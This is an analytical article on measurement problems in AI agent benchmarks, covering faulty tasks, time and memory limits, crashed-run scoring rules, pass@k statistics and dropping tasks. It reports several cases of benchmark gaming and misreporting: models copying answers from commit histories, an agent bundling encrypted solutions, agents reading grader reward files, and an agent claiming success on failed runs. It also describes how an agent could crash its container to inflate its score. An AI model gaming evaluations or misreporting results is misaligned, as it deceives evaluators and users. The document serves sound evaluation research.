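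Models can also pass tasks undeservedly by copying answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A task whose solution was copied may itself be sound, and repairing its tests would not prevent the copying.

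Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that leaderboards should publish their audit results and checks for leaked answers, along with a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. If the cleaner subset of SWE-bench Pro left out the 200 tasks from the lower count, the second score for the model at 80.3% could be anywhere from 72.9% to 100%, depending on how many of those 200 it had passed (derived). Repairing the tasks would keep them in the benchmark, but the models would have to run them again.

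## Terminal-Bench: repairs, time limits and crashed runs

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line jobs, such as compiling old software or recovering an archive's password. In May 2026 its maintainers repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 and released the result as version 2.1. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the repairs and compares 19 configurations on both versions. In its data, a faulty task, a time limit or a crashed run could give an agent a zero on a task it was able to do. The repairs added about 4 points to the average score, and extra time closed most of a 20-point gap between two harnesses. Crashed runs are harder to deal with because the right way to count them depends on what caused the crash.

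### What the repairs changed

The maintainers found the faults using users' complaints and AI agents that read each task's files and the records of earlier runs. The agents flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that the maintainers repaired (derived). They helped identify tasks that might be broken, but people still had to decide which ones were.

In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instructions and the tests did not match. In 12, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed since the benchmark's release. Eight had a faulty set-up or too little memory, time or processing power. Some tasks had more than one of these problems.

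| Task | Pass rate in version 2.0 | Pass rate in version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| sam-cell-seg | 0% | 53.3% |
| install-windows-3.11 | 0% | 23.3% |
| filter-js-from-html | 0% | 6.7% |
| overfull-hbox | 53.3% | 36.7% |

Pass rates on the first five tasks in the table rose from at most 15% to over 50%, mainly because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. These five tasks account for 62.7% of the sum of absolute changes across all 28 tasks. Their share of the net gain is larger, at 81%, because pass rates on ten of the other tasks fell after the repairs. The average on the 28 tasks rose from 34.6% to 48.1%, which adds 4.2 points to a score over all 89 (all derived).

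Three of the tasks had no successes in version 2.0. The published rates imply about 60 runs per task, and 60 straight failures give an upper limit of 5% on the success rate (derived). After the repair, agents passed sam-cell-seg 53% of the time. The 5% limit was correct for the faulty task but did not indicate what the agents could do.

Other faults had raised scores. On overfull-hbox, a broken set-up left the tests with no correct answer to compare against, so they accepted outputs that the repaired tests reject. The maintainers could find this kind of fault because they audited every task, unlike OpenAI with SWE-bench Verified. The other nine drops in score were 7 points or less, which could easily be chance with 60 runs per version.

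The company Z.ai had already published its own corrected version of the benchmark. Where instructions and tests did not match, Z.ai rewrote the instructions to state what the tests check. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because telling the agent what the tests check reveals part of the answer.

### Why the two weakest agents lost points

The repairs changed scores much more than the ranking. The rank correlation between the two versions is 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order, and no configuration moved more than three places. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports the largest gain, 12.1 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness, which climbed three places.

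Even if this configuration went from 0% to 100% on each of the five most improved tasks, its score would rise by only 5.6 points (derived). The rest of that gain must come from the other repaired tasks or from luck on the 61 unchanged tasks. Comparing its two scores on those 61 tasks would show how much was luck.

The two weakest configurations scored below 40% on version 2.0 and slightly lower on version 2.1. Buchanan and colleagues point out that 19 of the 28 repaired tasks are hard, so agents that rarely solve hard tasks have little to gain from the repairs. Many runs by weak agents also time out, and a corrected test doesn't help an agent that hasn't finished the work.

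This explains why the two gained little, but not why they lost points. The stricter tests probably account for some of the loss, and the rest could be chance. Under those tests, an agent that had always passed overfull-hbox undeservedly would lose 1.1 points (derived), with no gains elsewhere to offset them.

Deleting a task that every agent fails multiplies every score by the same factor, while repairing it adds points only for the agents that can do the task. The faulty tests had hidden some of the difference between strong and weak agents.

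### Time-outs

At the standard time limits, more than half of the failed runs on version 2.1 timed out. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Google's Gemini CLI. The two harnesses ran different models, so the figures don't show that Claude Code itself is slower.

When an agent times out, Terminal-Bench grades whatever work it has left behind, and 11.8% of the graded time-outs pass. The agent may, for example, have finished the job and spent the remaining time checking it. Suppose a configuration passes 60 of 100 runs, and half of its 40 failures are time-outs. About 23 of its runs would then have timed out, of which about 3 passed (derived). Scoring every time-out as zero would lower its score from 60% to about 57%.

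On SkillsBench, the same rule would make almost no difference. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026), a reanalysis of SkillsBench results, counts 1,029 unscored time-outs as zero because 385 of the 387 comparable time-outs with a score had scored zero. Other evaluators could make the same check before choosing a rule.

To find out how many failures the time limit caused, Buchanan and colleagues gave some configurations up to 32 times the standard time. They compared OpenAI's harness, Codex, with Terminus-2, a simple harness that works with models from any company. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex. Most of that gap disappeared with the longer limit. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

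GPT-5.4 could therefore do most of these tasks in either harness, but it needed longer in Terminus-2. The extra time matters to a user who is waiting for the result, but the standard scores don't show that Terminus-2 can't do the work when it is left running overnight.

### Coverage against budget

Buchanan and colleagues also plotted coverage against budget for six configurations. Coverage is the estimated share of tasks that a configuration solves in at least one of its runs, and budget is measured in time or in output tokens, the units of text that a model writes. The curve rises early if a configuration solves its tasks quickly. If it is still rising at the largest budget, the configuration would probably solve more tasks with more time.

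If a curve flattens at 80%, for example, extra time has stopped helping, and the agent is failing the other 20% of tasks for reasons other than time. Few runs still timed out at 32 times the standard limit, so for most configurations the time limit does not explain why the curve stays below 100%.

The agent may still be able to solve some of the remaining tasks, because a few runs can miss a rare success and some tasks may be faulty. GLM 5.1, a model from Z.ai, solved eight more tasks on version 2.1 than on 2.0 and overtook GPT-5.4, whose coverage barely changed. So faulty tasks were at least part of the reason GLM's curve flattened where it did on version 2.0, unless GLM was unusually lucky on 2.1.

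Two small Qwen 3.5 models had nearly the same curves on both versions, which fits the pattern that weak agents gain little from repairs. But some of their runs still timed out at the largest budget, so it is less certain that more time would not help them.

### Changing the time limit changes the test

Because scores depend so much on time, a leaderboard has to enforce the same limits for everyone. In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted a score that would have put its agent OB-1 first on an earlier version of the benchmark. The company had set a 30-minute limit for every task. This raised the limit on 75 of 80 tasks, most of which normally allowed five minutes. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains that the maintainers withheld the score until OpenBlock resubmitted with the correct limits.

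OB-1 regained first place the next day, but its results are poor evidence of whether the extra time had made much difference. Terminal-Bench later removed the agent from the leaderboard because its program contained encrypted solutions to tasks.

Newer versions of Terminal-Bench are meant to make the time limit matter less. Since version 3.0, agents have been told how long they have, so that they can plan their work. In version 4.0, every task has a limit of eight hours, which the leading models rarely or never reach. The maintainers require new runs after any change to time limits, memory or the set of tasks, and mark the change with a new first digit in the version number. If only the tests change, they can regrade the old runs.

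Scores from different versions of Terminal-Bench aren't comparable. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports a best score of 87.4% on version 2.1, which is now archived, while the best models scored about 34% on version 3.0 at its release.

### Memory limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a similar experiment with memory and processing power. Anthropic ran the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, ranging from no cap to a strict limit where the system shut down a task's container as soon as it exceeded the task's specified resources.

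| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Change in score from the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| As specified | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | Within noise |
| No cap | 0.5% | +6 points |

Up to three times the specification, extra resources prevented crashes but had no clear effect on the score. Anthropic found that most of the tasks that crashed under the strictest setting would have failed anyway. Above three times the specification, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points. Fewer errors can explain only part of that rise, so the extra resources must also have helped agents in runs that would not have crashed.

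In the bn-fit-modify task, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing several large data-analysis packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other AI models write the math themselves using Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. The crash therefore results from the agent's choice of method, although it looks like an infrastructure fault.

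The effect is smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory. Giving the tasks five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 tasks with ten runs each. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations had the same resources. That seems sensible for memory, but Buchanan and colleagues found that time limits can produce much larger gaps.

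### Whose fault is a crash?

In their analysis of failed runs, Buchanan and colleagues kept only runs that ended in a pass, a wrong answer or a time-out. They excluded about 27% of the runs they had collected because those ended in other ways, such as a lost connection to the model or a crashed container.

The filter affects the finding that most failures are time-outs. Suppose 27 of 100 runs crash and 60% of the other 73 pass. About 29 runs then fail without crashing, and if half of those time out, there are about 15 time-outs. Counting crashes as failures would raise the number of failures to 56, and time-outs would make up only about a quarter of them (derived).

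An evaluator can easily blame an agent for failures it didn't cause. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a test in which the service that processed a robot's camera images went offline. The agent correctly answered that vision was down, but the grader marked this as a failure. In an earlier experiment in the same project, 30 runs that ended with a connection error also counted as failures. The researchers now repeat such runs.

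Some failures result from the combination of harness and task. Z.ai found that Claude Code crashed on Terminal-Bench 2.0 when the container lacked a small software package. Z.ai fixed this and other problems in the task environments, which raised the score of Claude Opus 4.5 from 52.4% to 57.9%. One could blame the benchmark for leaving out a common package, or the harness for depending on it.

### Four rules for crashed runs

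Benchmarks published in 2026 follow different rules. *Group of Skills* (Zeng, Huo and colleagues, 2026) excludes infrastructure failures from the average but counts time-outs as failures. In its main comparison of two methods on SkillsBench, each method has 260 usable runs out of 261, so the missing run could change either score by at most 0.4 points (derived). Excluding runs is reasonable when so few are missing.

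*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeats a run if an infrastructure or connection failure ends it without a valid result. A run that times out or uses too much memory keeps its score, because the paper counts these as the agent's failures. Under this rule, the agent that used too much memory on bn-fit-modify would score zero and would not be rerun.

In *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents repair servers and networks with full administrator rights, so they can easily destroy the machine they are working on. Gao and colleagues repeat a run if something goes wrong before the agent starts. If something goes wrong later, they grade whatever is left of the machine, and the run scores zero if the damage prevents the tests from running. Each configuration has 36 runs, so one such zero can lower its score by up to 2.8 points (derived).

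A fourth option is to report bounds, as with the 23 SWE-bench tasks missing from GPT-5's score. The choice of rule matters only if results are missing, and Zhu and colleagues have results for all 1,080 of their runs.

Suppose an agent has 100 runs, of which 60 pass, 20 produce a wrong answer and 20 crash:

| Rule | Score | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the crashes | 75% | Crashes are unrelated to the agent and the task |
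| Repeat until there is a result | About 75% | Crashes are unrelated to the agent and the task |
| Count the crashes as zero | 60% | Every crashed run would have failed |
| Report bounds | 60% to 80% | Always, but the range can be wide |

Excluding crashed runs gives about the same score as repeating them, because both methods assume that the crashed runs would have done as well as the others. Anthropic's experiment suggests that this assumption is too optimistic when tight memory limits cause the crashes, since most of those runs would have failed anyway.

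Bounds avoid the assumption, but the range between them is as wide as the share of missing runs. With 27% missing, the range would be 27 points, too wide to separate most agents on a leaderboard. In that case, more reliable servers would help more than a better formula. Similarly, *SkillBuffBench* (2026) labels a result "not comparable" if infrastructure failures keep recurring.

### Which rules can an agent or evaluator exploit?

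An agent can raise its score under exclusion or repetition by causing a crash that looks like an infrastructure fault. In the example, suppose the agent would have failed 40 runs but crashed its container in 20 of them. Its true success rate is 60%, but either rule would give it about 75%. The effect is the same if the agent causes the crashes unintentionally, for instance because it tends to use up the memory when it is stuck.

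Gao and colleagues' rule prevents this because an agent gains nothing by breaking its environment. The precaution seems justified, since agents in their experiment interfered with the evaluation in other ways. The records of eight of the 18 configurations show attempts to inspect or use the grading system, and one agent ran the grading program and read the files containing its rewards.

Evaluators can exploit repetition even more easily, because they usually decide which failures to blame on the infrastructure. If an agent passes 60 of 100 runs, and the evaluator finds an excuse to repeat 10 of the 40 failures, the expected score rises to 66%, assuming the repeated runs also pass 60% of the time (derived). An evaluator who wants a model to do well could do this without noticing, by checking its failures for server problems more carefully than its passes.

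Repeating runs selectively is harder when the rule for excluding a run depends on the error rather than the outcome. In the robot experiments, a run with a connection error in the image-processing service now counts as inconclusive even if the agent passed, so the evaluator can't keep the passes and repeat only the failures. Liu and colleagues also fix in advance which new run will replace a failed one, so nobody can choose the best of several replacements.

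Counting every crash as zero removes the evaluator's discretion, but it lets an evaluator run a competitor's agent on unreliable servers and report the crashes as failures. The rule probably does little harm on SkillsBench, which uses it, because 72 of the 78 runtime errors that Li and colleagues recorded came from commands that ran too long, which is often the agent's fault.

Readers can check for uneven treatment if the evaluator publishes the number of crashed and repeated runs for each configuration. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) lists the reruns for each configuration, out of 882 runs each. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how agents use tools, reports how many runs were planned and how many were scored. In its additional experiments, 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs have scores, so the 11 missing runs could change an average over all planned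 runs by at most about half a point (derived). They could matter more if most were in one small comparison.

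## Repeated attempts: equal averages, different sets of solved tasks

Two agents with nearly the same average score can solve different numbers of tasks. With one harness, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 49.3% of its runs on a robotics benchmark and solved 19 of the 25 tasks at least once. With another, it succeeded in 45.3% of its runs but solved only 14 tasks. Repeated runs reveal such differences and show how many tasks an agent never solves. Those tasks shrink the average difference between two agents but hardly affect a paired significance test. Deleting them can therefore save a lot of computing, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence and can hide a later model's progress.

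### At least once, or every time

The usual measure of occasional success is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. One could run each task k times and count the tasks with a success, but luck has a large effect on that count. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the estimator that is now standard. The evaluator runs a task n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. Then

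pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k of the n runs. The fraction is the share of those picks that contain only failures. If a task passes once in three runs, for example, one of the three possible pairs contains only failures, so pass@2 is 2/3. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks, and one batch of n runs gives the score for every k up to n.

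Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises the common practice of reporting only pass@1, often from a single run.

The shortcut of calculating 1 − (1 − p)^k from the observed success rate p underestimates pass@k on average. For a task with a true success rate of 20% and five runs, the true pass@5 is 67%, but the shortcut gives 52% on average (derived). Both the shortcut and the standard estimator give zero when all five runs fail. When exactly one run succeeds, the shortcut gives 67% and the standard estimator gives 100%. The standard estimator is correct on average only because these 100% results offset the zeros.

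The strict counterpart, *pass^k*, is the probability that all k runs succeed:

pass^k = (c choose k) / (n choose k)

*AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Its pass@8 is 100% and its pass^8 is 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. That interpretation is too literal, because if the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. The pass^8 estimator is correct on average over many tasks, but for a single task with ten runs, the estimate rises from 2.2% with eight successes to 20% with nine and 100% with ten.

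Pass@k is the relevant measure for a user who can try several times and recognise a success, for instance by running a program's tests. Pass^k matters more when each failure has serious consequences.

### One model with two harnesses

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that controlled a simulated two-armed robot by writing code. The 25 tasks include hanging up a mug and opening a microwave. The agents received camera images but no object positions, and a hidden program graded the result. Each of nine configurations attempted every task three times from the same starting scene.

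Claude Opus 5 ran both in Claude Code and in a reference harness that Lyu and colleagues wrote for the benchmark.

| Harness for Claude Opus 5 | Tasks with 0 successes | 1 | 2 | 3 | Successful runs | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 6 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 37 of 75 | 19 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 34 of 75 | 14 |

With the reference harness, Opus 5 solved 19 tasks at least once, and 37 of its 57 runs on those tasks succeeded, or 65%. With Claude Code, it solved 14 tasks at least once, and 34 of its 42 runs on them succeeded, or 81% (both derived). Opus 5 therefore solves more tasks with the reference harness, but less consistently. The reference harness is ahead on pass@3, 76% to 56%, and Claude Code is ahead on pass^3, 36% to 28%.

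Either lead could be due to chance. A *sign test* counts the tasks on which each configuration did better, then calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven. The gap between 19 and 14 solved tasks would be the strongest evidence if five tasks were solved only with the reference harness and none only with Claude Code, but even that split has a p-value of 0.06. Eight of the 19 tasks were also solved in just one of three runs, so another three runs could easily fail to solve several of them.

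Opus 5 may also be able to solve some of the tasks it failed in Claude Code. Lyu and colleagues recorded whether the robot's grippers reached the places each task required, such as the mug or the rack. On average, the grippers reached 73.6% of these places with the reference harness and 73.4% with Claude Code. Lyu and colleagues' own scripts completed all 25 tasks within the same limits, so the tasks are physically possible, but the scripts used object positions that the agents didn't have.

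A pass@3 of 76% can overstate the share of tasks on which a user who tries three times will get a usable result, because the user also has to know which attempt worked. The agent's own report is an unreliable way to tell. With the reference harness, Opus 5 reported success in 13 of its 38 failed runs.

Two weaker configurations show the same trade-off. Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 15 runs and solved eight tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in only 12 runs but solved nine tasks. Their success rates on the tasks they solved were 63% and 44%, respectively (derived).

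### A tie at 34.72%

*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on adding rules to video games, and a program checks at every step of the simulation that the game obeys them. A typical rule lets a character climb steps only up to a certain height. Three of the configurations each attempted all 72 tasks three times, so the published pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3 are enough to work out how many tasks had zero, one, two or three successes.

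| Model | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 | Tasks with 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 45.37% | 62.50% | 27.78% | 27, 12, 13, 20 |
| GLM-5.2 | 34.72% | 48.61% | 22.22% | 37, 11, 8, 16 |
| Kimi-K3 | 34.72% | 51.39% | 15.28% | 35, 10, 16, 11 |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 each succeeded in 75 of 216 runs. Kimi-K3 had at least one success on two more tasks than GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.2 succeeded on every attempt at five more tasks than Kimi-K3. So GLM-5.2 looks slightly better for a developer who wants to run an agent once and rely on the answer.

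The exact tie is partly a coincidence. For both models, scores from single passes through the benchmark had a standard deviation of 3.67 points, or between two and three tasks, so a difference of two tasks in coverage is very weak evidence.

All three models solve far more tasks at least once in three attempts (pass@3) than they solve in all three (pass^3). The ratio is about 2.2 for Qwen-3.8-Max and GLM-5.2, and 3.4 for Kimi-K3. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding work other than fixing reported bugs, reports similar ratios, from two to three.

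The difference between pass@3 and pass^3 can measure inconsistency, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that always fails from one that always succeeds. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analyses with several stages, GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts on each of 18 tasks in one group. Both measures are zero on those tasks, so the difference is also zero.

### Coverage from one, two and three runs

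Coverage in the sense of "solved at least once" is pass@k, so it rises with more runs while the covered-task score falls. The two Opus 5 configurations show how quickly this happens (derived with the standard estimator):

| Runs counted | Reference: coverage | Reference: covered-task score | Claude Code: coverage | Claude Code: covered-task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3% | 100% | 45.3% | 100% |
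| 2 | 65.3% | 76% | 52.0% | 87% |
| 3 | 76.0% | 65% | 56.0% | 81% |

Coverage values from different numbers of runs are generally not comparable. Comparing Claude Code's coverage after three runs (56%) with the reference harness's coverage after one (49.3%) would rank the wrong harness first.

The exception is when the agent with fewer runs has the higher coverage, because giving it more runs could only widen the gap. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* has an example with two sizes of Gemma 4 on the same 26 programming tasks. Configurations of the larger model solved 11 tasks with four runs per task, while the smaller model solved five with six runs per task.

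How quickly coverage grows with more runs also shows how much tasks differ in difficulty. If every robot task had the same 45.3% chance of success with Claude Code, three runs would cover 84% of the tasks, but they covered only 56%. With the reference harness, equal difficulty would give 87%, and the actual coverage was 76% (both derived). *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends checking for such a gap before treating runs as independent draws with one common success rate. In Claude Code, Opus 5 mostly succeeds and fails on the same tasks each time, so further runs would probably add fewer new tasks than with the reference harness.

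### The same total from different tasks

Even when the number of solved tasks stays the same, the set of solved tasks can change. Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Savings*, studied methods for shortening the history of an agent's earlier actions and results, which the model otherwise rereads at every step. They ran Qwen3.5-35B-A3B three times with each method on each of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks and counted a task as solved if at least two runs succeeded.

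The agent solved 53 tasks with the full history and 52 with a method that deletes old tool results and then summarises the remaining history. With this method, it solved seven tasks it had failed with the full history, but failed eight it had solved. With another method, it gained seven tasks and lost nine.

A user whose regular jobs are among the eight lost tasks would notice a difference that doesn't show in the total. But some of this turnover would occur even if nothing had changed. If a task has a 50% chance of success per run, two separate sets of three runs will differ about half the time on whether the agent solves it. Thirty such tasks would produce about 15 changes, as many as Satish and colleagues observed (derived).

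Such changes were common for the small coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, which attempted 128 tasks four times in each of two sessions, with no modification in between. The number of successes differed on 29 tasks, although the total changed only from 103 to 97 of 512 runs per session. Most of those changes may be too small to turn a solved task into an unsolved one, but they show why measuring turnover requires running the unmodified agent twice. Satish and colleagues could make that comparison by adding a second set of three runs with the full history.

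They conclude that developers should adapt the method to the task. The seven gains and eight losses are weak support for this, because many of them could be due to chance. The evidence is better that the simplest method, which deletes the oldest messages, does harm. With it, the agent gained three tasks and lost 14 (sign-test p = 0.01, derived). This is one of 12 methods, so the p-value somewhat overstates the evidence.

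Together, the full history and the first method solved 60 tasks, but we should expect fewer from an agent that always chose the better of the two, because the combined count includes tasks that either configuration solved by luck. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* makes this point about six configurations of a larger Gemma model, each run once on 70 tasks. The best configuration solved 44 tasks, and all six together solved 50. If all six had the same chance of solving any given task, the 50 would be pass@6 for one agent, and choosing between them would gain nothing.

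### Tasks that a small agent never solved

The small agent runs on Gemma 4 E4B and fixes reported problems in Python projects. In eight runs, it solved 10 of the 128 tasks every time, 35 in some but not all runs, and 83 never. Two modified versions, run four times each, solved seven of those 83 between them, leaving 76 tasks unsolved in all 16 runs.

The graders accepted a correct solution to every task, so faulty tests probably don't explain most of these failures. Unlike many agents on Terminal-Bench, the agent did not need more time. It reached the time limit in only 0.4% of its failed runs on these tasks, and in 93% it submitted a fix that the tests rejected. The agent may still be able to solve some of the 76 tasks, since 16 straight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 17%.

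But more runs would probably add few solved tasks. In another experiment, the same agent solved 82 of 231 tasks at least once in four runs. Four variants with differently formatted prompts added 16 runs per task, and the formatting had no detectable effect on the success rate. All 20 runs together covered 96 tasks, so five times as many runs raised coverage only from 35% to 42% (derived).

In this situation, a change to the agent can affect only a minority of the tasks. With the most successful modification, which added a step carried out by a second agent, the agent passed 118 of 512 runs, compared with 97 for the original agent in the same session. The number of successes rose on 24 tasks, fell on 11 and stayed the same on 93, including all 76 that no version ever solved.

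### Unchanged tasks and significance tests

The 21 extra successes add 4.1 points to the average score over all 128 tasks, 10.1 points when the 76 tasks that no version solved are excluded, and 15 points on the 35 tasks where the number of successes changed. The last two figures are derived. All three come from the same runs, so the larger ones are not stronger evidence.

Like McNemar's test, a sign test uses only the tasks whose results differ. Here those are 24 rises and 11 falls, so the p-value is 0.041 with or without the unchanged tasks (derived). The usual form of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test also leaves out unchanged tasks, but it takes the size of each change into account. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the Wilcoxon test to compare success counts task by task.

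A paired t-test does use the unchanged tasks, but they nearly cancel out. The test divides the average change by its standard error. If D is the sum of the changes, V is the sum of their squares and N is the number of tasks, then

t = D × √(N − 1) / √(N × V − D²)

An unchanged task adds nothing to D or V. When N is large, it nearly cancels between the numerator and denominator of t, so t approaches D/√V, which doesn't depend on N.

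For the small agent, D is 21. The smallest changes consistent with the published totals are 16 tasks that gain one success, eight that gain two and 11 that lose one, which give a V of 59.

| Tasks included (all tests derived) | Average gain | Sign test, p | Paired t |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 4.1 points | 0.041 | 2.81 |
| The 52 that some version solved | 10.1 points | 0.041 | 2.93 |
| The 35 that changed | 15.0 points | 0.041 | 3.04 |

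The average gain more than triples from top to bottom, while t rises by only 8%. If some of the changes were larger than assumed here, all three t-values would be lower and even closer together.

An unpaired test treats each agent's 512 runs as independent draws with a single success rate, so it counts the differences between easy and hard tasks as random noise. On all 128 tasks, it gives a p-value of 0.11. Dropping the 76 unsolved tasks lowers this to 0.04, which would make the result significant without any new runs (both derived). The test overestimates the noise. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, variation between repeated runs accounted for only about a third of the variance the test assumes. A paired test fixes this, so no tasks need to be dropped.

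The evidence for this modification is weaker than the sign test suggests, because tasks from the same software project tend to succeed or fail together. A test that allows for this gives a one-sided p-value of 0.04, twice that of the one-sided sign test and above the limit of 0.025 set before the experiment. The modification was also the third one tested, and it was designed after the results of an earlier test on the same tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* therefore classes the improvement as unconfirmed.

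These calculations also matter when planning an experiment, because an improvement is easier to detect with more tasks on which the result could change. Adding a hundred tasks that neither agent can solve to a set of 128 would not help.

### When to drop tasks

The comparison of the small agent with its modified version took 1,024 runs, and 608 of them (59%) were on the 76 tasks that no version solved (derived). Skipping those tasks would have saved those runs without changing the sign test, but it is hard to know in advance which tasks to skip.

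Dropping the 83 tasks that the original agent had never solved biases the comparison against the modified agent if some of the runs used to choose those tasks also serve as the baseline. The modified agent could only have improved on them, so dropping them removes rises but no falls. The two modified versions solved seven of the 83. If the better version solved all seven, dropping the 83 would leave 17 rises and 11 falls, and the p-value of the sign test would increase from 0.041 to 0.34 (derived).

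Dropping tasks after seeing the results can bias a comparison in the other direction. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* simulated modifications with no real effect and tested them under strict rules for accepting an improvement. At most 1.9% of them passed when all tasks were included and differed only by chance, but 32% to 41% passed when the worst tasks were dropped after the results were known.

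It is safer to use earlier runs of the original agent to choose the tasks, then make fresh runs of both versions on those tasks. The result applies only to the chosen tasks, but that is often good enough for a small change to the same model. The two modifications passed so few runs on the 83 tasks that skipping these tasks would have lost little information.

Dropping tasks that earlier models never solved could hide much of a new model's advantage. Suppose Lyu and colleagues had dropped the 11 robot tasks that Opus 5 never solved in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest configuration, solved 22 of the 25 tasks, so it solved at least eight of those 11. On the full benchmark, Astra succeeds in 73.3% of its runs and Opus 5 in 45.3%, a difference of 28 points. On the 14 remaining tasks, Opus 5 succeeds in 81% of its runs, so Astra could lead by at most 19 points (derived).

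*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tests a more systematic way to save money, which is to run only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts passed. This excludes tasks that agents nearly always solve or nearly always fail. About five to ten agents must first complete the full benchmark. The method fails on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, because only about four tasks fall within the range. The chosen tasks also become less suitable as agents improve, especially after a sudden jump in ability.

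Other methods choose a smaller set of tasks without looking at any agent's results. This avoids choosing tasks that happen to suit one agent, but these methods have no direct way to recognise the tasks that agents always fail, so they can't save money by skipping them. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compares fourteen such methods on ten agent benchmarks.

Researchers looking for new abilities need tasks that agents always fail. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) examines whether making an explicit plan helps agents use websites. Five models each attempted 381 tasks five times without a planning step. The study focuses on the 158 tasks that no model solved in these 25 attempts, because a success with planning could mean that planning makes a new task possible. A single success would not be convincing evidence, since 25 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 11% without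 planning (derived).

*CoworkerBench* (2026), a benchmark of office work, also kept tasks that agents were failing. During development, up to four models attempted each of its 100 tasks. At least one model failed each task, and all four failed 46 of them. These 46 tasks may contribute little to a comparison of those four models, but they leave room to measure better ones.

A team that tests many small changes can use the reduced set for routine comparisons and run the full benchmark whenever it adopts a new model. If an agent then solves a dropped task even once, that task should go back into the routine set, and both agents being compared need fresh runs on it before the next comparison.

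## Program speed benchmarks: what a failed task is worth when the score is not pass or fail

On a pass/fail benchmark, a failed task scores zero because it adds nothing to the number of tasks completed. Failure has no equally obvious value on a benchmark that measures how much faster an agent makes a program. A speedup of 0 would mean the new program never finishes, but someone given a broken program can usually keep using the old one, which is a speedup of 1. If the score is a cost or a running time, a zero would give the failed task the best possible result. Benchmark designers have to pick a value for failed tasks or leave them out, and their choice can change which agent ranks first.

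### KernelBench and the share of fast programs

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave models 250 pieces of machine-learning code written with the PyTorch library and asked for faster replacements. The replacements contain kernels, programs that run on a graphics processor. A replacement counts as correct if its output matches the original's on five random inputs. Its speedup is the original's running time divided by its own.

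Some models write a few very fast kernels and others write many slow but correct ones. To compare them, Ouyang and colleagues introduced *fast_p*, the share of all tasks for which the model's program is correct and more than p times as fast as the reference:

**fast_p = tasks with a correct program and a speedup above p / all tasks**

With p = 0, fast_p is the ordinary pass rate, and with p = 1 it counts only correct programs that run faster than the reference. A failed task misses every threshold, so it doesn't need a speedup value, but it stays in the denominator. DeepSeek-V3 wrote no correct kernel for 34 of the 100 simplest tasks in 100 attempts at each, so its fast_p on that group can't exceed 66% at any threshold.

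The mean speedup over correct programs only has no such limit, and it can rise when an agent gets worse. Suppose an agent reaches 3× on six easy tasks and 1.2× on four hard ones, and a later version fails the hard ones:

| Measure | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speedup, correct programs only | 2.28× | 3.00× |
| Mean speedup, failures count as 1× | 2.28× | 2.20× |
| fast_1 | 100% | 60% |
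| fast_2 | 60% | 60% |

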